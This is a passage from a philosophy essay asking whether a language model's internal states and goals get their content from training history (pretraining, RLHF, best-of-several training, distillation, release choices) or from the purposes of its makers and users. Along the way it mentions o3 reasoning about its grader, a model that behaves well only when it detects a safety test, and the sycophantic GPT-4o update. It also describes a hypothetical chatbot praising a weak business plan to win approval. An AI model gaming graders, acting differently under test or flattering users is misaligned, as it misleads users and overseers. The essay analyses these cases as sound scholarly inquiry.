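Growth depends on how useful the mechanism is and on how much influence it already has. With several mechanisms of this kind, each one's *share* of the total influence follows the replicator equation, with 2*g* as its fitness. Suppose two mechanisms each start with an influence of 0.1, and *g* is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their influences grow at rates of 0.18 and 0.10. After a step of size 0.5, their influences are 0.19 and 0.15, and the first mechanism's share has risen from 50% to 56%.

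The two also compete if they correct the same errors. As the better mechanism removes those errors, *g* falls for both, and the weaker one may stop growing while it is still small. Weight decay can then gradually remove it. Such mechanisms affect one another's chances of lasting, so they could form a population in Garson's sense, in pretraining as well as in reinforcement learning.

Real networks are far less tidy than this, and the experimental evidence is limited. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned addition on a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. At first the network memorised the examples it had seen. Later it placed the numbers around a circle and added them there, which also works for sums it hasn't seen. One method replaced another within a single network, as we would expect if they had competed. But the memorised answers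 could have faded for unrelated reasons while the better method developed. Other researchers found networks that had learned a different method for the same sums, so the loss alone doesn't determine which mechanism a network ends up with. These findings also concern methods for adding numbers, which are very different from goals.

A goal can also face competition in reinforcement learning. A model usually writes several answers to the same question, and after the first few words its internal states differ from one answer to the next. Suppose it writes eight answers about the museum, and in three of them it considers what the reader already believes. Those three get an average reward of 2, and the other five average 1.2. The three are above the overall average of 1.5, so training makes answers like them more likely, along with whatever led the model to consider the reader. The results for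 o3 fit this pattern, because a model that reasons in words can think about its grader in some attempts and not in others.

A goal that was equally active in all eight answers couldn't explain why some did better. Selection needs variation, so a goal that never varied was never selected over an alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a proposal by Schwartz on which a trait without variation keeps its function as long as it remains useful. That would let a goal keep a function it had acquired earlier, but it wouldn't give a function to a goal that had been constant from the start.

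### Being told and being chosen

Papineau's example of learning as selection is a child who says "blue" at various things and hears "yes" when she gets it right. Kingsbury objects that children learn words perfectly well without this feedback. She also doubts the wider claim that we acquire beliefs by selection. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France comes to believe it without first trying out "Paris is the capital of Spain" and finding that it works less well. Kingsbury says this is definitely not selection. Price's example of such learning is a lion cub that learns to hunt by watching older lions, before it has caught anything itself.

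Pretraining is mostly like the reader's case. The network makes a prediction first, but the text then supplies the right word whatever the prediction was. Training on ratings is closer to the child's case, and Papineau's account may describe chatbots better than it describes children.

A third method is closer still to what a breeder does. The model generates several answers, a rater or reward model picks the best, and developers then train the model to predict that answer. Suppose the museum model outputs "open" with probability 0.2 and "closed" with probability 0.8, and the raters always prefer "open". If the model generates four answers, the chance that at least one is "open" is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. A model that learns to match the winning answers will therefore output "open" about 59% of the time after one round. After a second round, it will do so 1 − 0.41⁴, or about 97%, of the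 time.

| Method | Who wrote the text | What the text competed with | Closest kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | People | Nothing | Reading or watching |
| Policy gradient | The model | The average reward of its answers | Operant conditioning |
| Training on the best of several | The model | The model's other answers | Breeding |

The last step of the third method uses the same loss as pretraining, and the gradient has the same form. The update to the weights doesn't depend on whether the word "open" came from an encyclopedia or from the model's own winning answer. So whether gradient descent is selection depends on where the text came from. The same calculation can be the last stage of a selective process or of one more like teaching.

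Kingsbury's definition of selection also requires repetition. If developers use direct preference optimisation on a single set of ranked answers, the answers compete, but the winners don't produce a new generation that competes in turn. Kingsbury would call that sorting. It becomes selection when the trained model writes new answers and the developers repeat the cycle.

### Text, raters and glaciers

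These objections are stronger against pretraining than against reinforcement learning, because in pretraining the network doesn't generate texts that could compete with one another. On a strict view like Kingsbury's, pretraining probably isn't selection, so selection gives the states of a purely pretrained model no more content than it gives Swampman's. On Garson's view, whether pretraining is selection depends on whether mechanisms inside the network compete. On Shea's view, pretraining is the right kind of process.

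The claim that pretraining produces text-directed goals was already weak, because the network's predictions never affected the text. It is weaker still if pretraining can't give functions to the network's states. This might strengthen the claim about raters, because in a model that had gone through both kinds of training, every selected function would then come from rewarded answers, and so from whatever earned the reward.

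But a goal of convincing the reader needs a concept of a reader, and the network formed that concept in pretraining. If pretraining gives states no content, the concept was about nothing when reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning could then give it a function, provided that the concept affected which answers were rewarded. The model's state for glaciers may never have affected any reward, in which case it would still be about nothing. It would be odd if the concept of a reader had content and the state for glaciers had none, when pretraining formed both in the same way. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to prefer Garson's or Shea's account. Pretraining may then give states content after all, and the text-directed claim is again merely weak.

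Millikan could avoid the odd result without calling pretraining selection. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff defends Millikan's account of how new traits get functions. A chameleon's skin is supposed to match the surface it sits on, even if no chameleon has matched that colour before, because selection favoured the mechanism that changes the skin. Similarly, a model's state for glaciers could get its function from the training procedure that formed it, even if the state itself was never selected over alternatives. But natural selection produced the chameleon's mechanism, whereas people wrote the training procedure, so any function the model's states derived from that procedure would depend on what those people built it to do.

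## Which part of a model's history counts, and could its makers' purposes count instead?

Before people use a model, its developers usually pretrain it on text, adjust it to human ratings, and then train it further on tests and graders. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss during training, but each of these stages has a different loss. A state that formed in one stage may have lasted through later stages for different reasons. Anyone who thinks that training history fixes content therefore has to say which part of the history counts.

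### Where a trait came from and why it is still there

Biologists face the same question about feathers. Feathers first appeared on dinosaurs that couldn't fly, probably because they kept the animals warm or helped them attract mates, but a pigeon's wing feathers help it fly. In 1982, Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba reserved the word "function" for what a trait was originally selected for, and called later benefits "effects". By their standard, flight is an effect of feathers, although it may be the function of later changes in their shape.

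In 1994, Peter Godfrey-Smith argued instead for a *modern-history* view, on which a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it recently. Pigeons' wing feathers are for flying because, in recent generations, pigeons that flew badly left fewer offspring. On this view, a trait can also lose a function. The ancestors of blind cavefish had eyes for seeing, but seeing stopped helping to maintain those eyes long ago, so the remnants are no longer for seeing.

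*The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* (2002) objects that many traits with obvious functions may not have been selected for those functions recently. They may have lasted because no animal lacked them, or because selection favoured them for other effects. Schwartz therefore proposes that a trait can keep its function by remaining useful. Both explanations for why a trait lasts matter for language models, where much survives from one stage of training to the next.

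### From pretraining to ratings

Suppose pretraining leaves a network with a state that represents what a reader would like to hear. The state helps the network predict sales emails, campaign speeches and love letters. After RLHF, the same state steers the model's own answers towards what its user would like to hear.

If origin fixes function, the state's function is still to predict text, and its steering of answers is a side effect. On the modern-history view, its function depends on why it survived RLHF. If training kept the state because the answers it steered got higher ratings, it has acquired a new, directive function. The state began as a description of other people's readers, but it would now be one of the model's goals.

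*The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly claims that fine-tuning kept the states behind accurate answers *because* they helped. But a state can survive fine-tuning for other reasons. Suppose weight decay removes one part in 100,000 of an unused connection's strength at each update, and nothing else affects the connection. It still has 90% of its strength after 10,000 updates, and falls to 5% only after about 300,000. Surviving a short period of fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a state helped.

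The state might also share weights with something else that the ratings favoured. A third possibility comes from the penalty that RLHF usually includes for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the state makes no difference to the reward, but weakening it would shift the model's outputs. The penalty would then push the outputs back, so training would maintain the state because it keeps the model's writing as it was after pretraining. That function has nothing to do with pleasing raters, so even a modern-history theorist can't assume that everything left in a model after RLHF is aimed at them.

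Researchers could try to separate these explanations by halving the state's influence partway through RLHF and then continuing to train two copies of the model. One copy would be trained with the reward but no penalty, and the other with the penalty but the same reward for every answer.

| Recovers with the reward alone? | Recovers with the penalty alone? | What probably maintained the state |
|---|---|---|
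| Yes | No | The ratings |
| No | Yes | Keeping the output as it was |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither, so training left it alone |

Another check would be to have raters stop rewarding pleasant answers. If the state recovers just as well, the ratings were reinforcing it because of something else it does.

These experiments show what training *would* have done if the state had weakened or stopped helping. A strict modern-history theorist also requires training to have actually maintained the state to some degree. This is probably not hard to satisfy for a state that the model uses often, since later updates keep repairing it, but it is harder for a state that the ratings rarely affected.

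It is also unclear how recent the selection must be. A hedgehog's ability to hibernate does nothing for it in July, but the ability keeps its function through the summer because winter comes every year. Stages of training, however, often happen only once. If the last month of a model's training consists entirely of mathematics problems, a state concerned with what readers like to hear may do nothing all month. Whether that state still has a function then depends on whether we look back one month or six, and nothing about training gives us a reason to choose one over the other.

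### Choosing among finished models

The weights stop changing when training ends, and after that a state lasts because a company keeps the file. But companies don't keep every file. They train many versions, release a few, and withdraw those that cause trouble or have too few users. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that language models have a specific training objective but are also selected for their capabilities in a more evolutionary sense.

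This process fits Kingsbury's definition of selection better than most training does. Several versions exist at once and compete, and the winner spreads to thousands of machines. Developers may also build the next version from the winner, which gives the process the repeated cycles she requires.

What release decisions select for depends on who is choosing. If a company releases whichever version its trial users like best, honesty affects the choice only when it affects what those users like. If the company rejects any version that fails a safety test, it selects for passing the test, and a version that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass. A company can also withdraw a version after release, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

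Selection among finished models is too coarse to build a complicated goal. Choosing one version out of sixteen provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, about as much as the network gets from eight tokens to which it had assigned a probability of 0.7 each. Pretraining a large model uses trillions of tokens. But four bits are enough to decide whether to keep a goal that training has already built. Suppose eight of the sixteen versions have a goal of pleasing their readers, and the company releases one of the eight because trial users enjoyed its answers. The goal is then still in use because of its effect on those users, whose tastes may differ from those of the raters who first reinforced it.

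### Copies and imitators

Søgaard thinks that giving content only to fine-tuned models leads to absurd results. A pretrained model might already be so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. On the view he is criticising, the fine-tuned chatbot would refer to things in the world and the original wouldn't, even though they have the same parameters. If people then uploaded both and others made further copies, a website could host two identical files, only one of which understood language.

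A modern-history theorist can deny that this first pair differs. If fine-tuning never changed a weight, it never weakened or restored anything, so it gave the chatbot no function that the original lacked. But suppose the weights had drifted during fine-tuning, and training had kept correcting them until they happened to end exactly where they began. The chatbot would then have a history of maintenance that the original lacks, and the theorist would have to accept that identical networks can have different contents.

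That isn't obviously absurd. Imagine two islands whose hares have identical white coats. On one island, white hares survived because foxes couldn't see them in the snow. The other island had no foxes, and white hares survived there because their fur was warmer. We would naturally say that the coats have different functions, and that each hare's young inherit the function along with the coat. A copied file can inherit its functions in the same way, since it has its weights because the original had them.

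Søgaard's second case puts more strain on this reply. One company fine-tunes a copy of a model to be non-sexist, another fine-tunes a copy to be socialist, and the resulting models are identical. He asks whether the same output from each would mean different things. Different functions for the internal states are no stranger than the hares' coats, but it is harder to accept that the same sentence has different meanings, because a user could examine every weight and still not discover what it meant. And since the two models behave identically, whatever content their histories give them can't help anyone predict what either will do.

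Models that learn by imitation raise a different problem, because their updates depend on another model's outputs. Developers often train a small "student" model to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". In the simplest method, if the teacher gives token *i* probability *q*ᵢ and the student gives it *p*ᵢ, the loss is −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, and its gradient on the student's score for that token is *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ. Suppose the teacher is the museum model after RLHF, which answers "open" with probability 0.65, and the student starts at 0.2. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45, so the student learns to say "open" more often. If the museum reopens on Mondays, or all the raters change their minds, the student's updates stay the same unless the teacher changes.

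The student's own training thus selects for matching the teacher, and as in pretraining, the student can't affect what it has to match. Yet the student flatters people because the teacher did, and the teacher did because flattery earned approval. Millikan allows words and customs to have functions through copying, so she could say that the flattering phrases keep their function when the student picks them up. But the student may still lack the teacher's goal, because it learned only from the teacher's outputs and may produce the same phrases by a different mechanism.

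### Weights with no history

A random-number generator could produce the same weights as a trained network, though for a network with a billion 16-bit weights the chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 4.8 billion. The case matters only because it separates what a network is like from how it came about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses Davidson's Swampman to examine whether content needs the right origin, or whether learning, design and a state's role in the system can also provide it.

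They favour Shea's answer. A new Swampman has no settled content, but his states can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. But talking to people doesn't change a swamp network's weights, so it could stay contentless through years of useful conversations unless someone trained it further. It could also acquire content through selection among finished models. If a company tries the network, finds its answers better than those of its rivals and keeps it for that reason, the network's parts have begun to persist because of their results.

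*Making AI Intelligible* calls it "an arguably bad result" that a creature without a selection history would have no content. Others accept the result. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares an accidental duplicate of a language model to marks that happen to form words on a beach, and concludes that the duplicate wouldn't be stating truths. A theory that gives the duplicate content from the start would have to base content on present facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts teleological theories, which rely on correlations in the environment where evolution or learning took place, with informational theories, which rely more on correlations in the current environment. It also describes theories based on use, which we can apply by altering a state and watching how the outputs change. This test would give the same results for the trained network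 and its accidental duplicate.

### Purposes instead of history

A language model is an artefact, and we don't usually look at an artefact's history of selection to find out what it is for. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because people make and use corkscrews to do that. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* applies this idea to AI. The programme of ESPP (2026), a European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference, lists this talk abstract under Iwan Williams's name. In his earlier work on language models, Williams used training history to decide what counts as success.

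He now proposes that an AI system has the *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict text. This changes how we should assess a purely pretrained model that still answers "Warsaw" after Poland moves its capital. If a school is using the model to teach geography, the answer is a failure, however likely it is as a continuation of the text.

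Goals are parts of a system, and it is less clear how people's purposes could give functions to parts that nobody designed. The maker of a corkscrew knows what the spiral is for, but engineers don't know what most of the components in a neural network do. Williams reports that Hurshman's *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) argues that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

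Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, some of which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this and could not have conceived of it. Williams maintains that the minerals still had the function of forming the plates, because doing so contributed to what the Romans wanted, which was concrete that would survive in the sea. In general, a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's deployment function, whether or not anyone knows about it.

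*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* has an example that supports Williams. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. "Samuel" in each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. The general purposes of the people who set up the system are enough to determine which one.

The concrete example may support Williams less than it seems to. Roman builders presumably kept using the recipes whose concrete lasted and dropped the others. If so, the minerals have a history of selection too, and that history might be why we are inclined to say that they were *for* something. A fairer test is the first harbour wall built with this mixture, supposing its builders chose the mixture by a lucky guess. Williams's account implies that the minerals in that wall already had the function of forming plates.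 A selected-effects theorist would say that they just happened to form plates, and that the plates happened to be useful. Hurshman could say the same about a component of a new network.

One of Williams's three requirements for an account of functions in AI is that it be *normative*, so that a part can malfunction and not merely behave differently. Cummins's account struggles to meet this requirement, but Williams thinks deployment functions meet it because people's purposes determine how the whole system is supposed to behave, and a part malfunctions when it stops making its usual contribution to that behavior. Another requirement is that the account allow for *misrepresentation*. Suppose a town uses a chatbot to tell visitors the museum's opening hours, and one of the chatbot's states normally carries information about which day a visitor has asked about. If the state indicates Tuesday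 when the visitor asked about Monday, it misrepresents the day.

His third requirement is *explanatory relevance*, and he thinks only deployment functions satisfy it. Researchers who study the insides of models want to predict and fix failures and build models that serve people better. They usually want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, whatever role training gave it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes this approach, treating deep networks as mechanisms with purposes and assessing them by finding out what their parts contribute. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on selection history themselves, but in their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* they allow that neural networks may need a substantially different theory. They require any such theory to distinguish content from correlation, explain error, identify which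 states have content, and help predict what happens when we intervene on those states. A theory could meet all four conditions without mentioning history.

### Flattery as success and as failure

Suppose a chatbot's makers intend it to give honest help, but its training rewarded responses that won approval, and it acquired the goal of winning the user's approval. A user shows it a weak business plan, and is delighted when the chatbot calls the plan brilliant. The chatbot has achieved its goal if we read its training history as selecting for approval, but it has failed by the standard of its makers' purposes.

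The makers' purposes are not the only ones, though, since Williams counts design, deployment and use.

| Standard | Verdict on the praise |
|---|---|
| Makers who want honest help | Failure |
| A user who wants an accurate opinion | Failure |
| A user who wants cheering up | Success |
| A company that wants subscribers to return | Success, if the user returns |
| Training that rewarded approval | Success |

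Several of these standards can apply to the same answer at once. That is fine for a tool, since a knife can be for both cutting bread and opening letters, but it is more of a problem if the standards are supposed to determine the one thing a goal is about.

It is also hard to derive any content for the flattering goal from deployment functions. A component gets a deployment function by contributing to what people use the system for. If people use the chatbot only for honest help and the goal merely gets in the way, the goal has no deployment function to perform badly. On this account, we could then call the chatbot's behaviour a failure but couldn't say what the goal was aiming at. Williams could reply that the goal contributes on other occasions, perhaps by making the chatbot tactful or attentive to what its user needs. That might give it the function of representing what users want. But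 this description, though useful to us, leaves out the approval that the chatbot was trying to get.

The verdict that the chatbot has failed is useful to someone who wants to repair it, or to a customer who wants a refund. Training history doesn't help them, because by its standard nothing has gone wrong. It is more useful to a researcher who suspects that a model has a goal nobody intended. For example, nobody deployed o3 to please its graders, so its purposes give us no reason to look for a state that represents what graders reward, but its training does. Williams says the roles that training stabilises may differ from the tasks people use a model for, and treats this as a reason to set those roles aside. But a researcher looking for unintended goals is trying to find that difference. His third requirement therefore supports using deployment functions to explain how a model does its job,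 and training history to investigate what else it might be doing.

### Does the content belong to the model?

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes a representation *for someone* from a representation *per se*. A squiggle on paper normally represents something only for the people who use it. The bent metal strip inside a thermostat is harder to classify. Its function is to measure temperature because somebody put it there for that purpose, but it would seem to lose that function if we used the thermostat for something else, even though nothing inside the thermostat had changed.

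If a model's contents come from its deployment, the same internal state can have different functions for two customers who use the same copy at the same moment, one for honest criticism and the other for encouragement. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* accepts that a language model's reference is derivative, but points out that a thermostat's display can still be true or false. It bases reference on the designers' intentions, though, rather than those of current users. So people who appeal to purposes also have to choose between origin and present use. A swamp network that a company started using this morning would have functions on Williams's account, but it would lack the designers that set ChatGPT apart from an accident.

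Derivative content may be enough for a model's answers. A train timetable is about trains, even though its content comes entirely from the people who print and read it. Goals are different because we attribute them to explain what a system itself is pursuing. A couple might have a child so that someone will take over their farm, but this doesn't give the child a desire to farm.

Training history, like use, is outside the model, and two identical networks can differ in either. But the history helps to explain why the model has the state. A customer's purpose explains why the model is running on a particular computer. It explains the state only if similar purposes influenced the training or led someone to keep this model and discard another.

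Both standards can apply to a working dog. A farmer uses a sheepdog to get sheep into a pen, but after generations of breeding the dog may only want to keep them bunched together. If such a dog bunches the sheep against a river bank, it has done what it wanted but not what the farmer uses it for. We learn what the dog wants from its breeding and from watching it work. The farmer's plans for the sheep are evidence of what it wants only to the extent that they influenced which dogs farmers bred.
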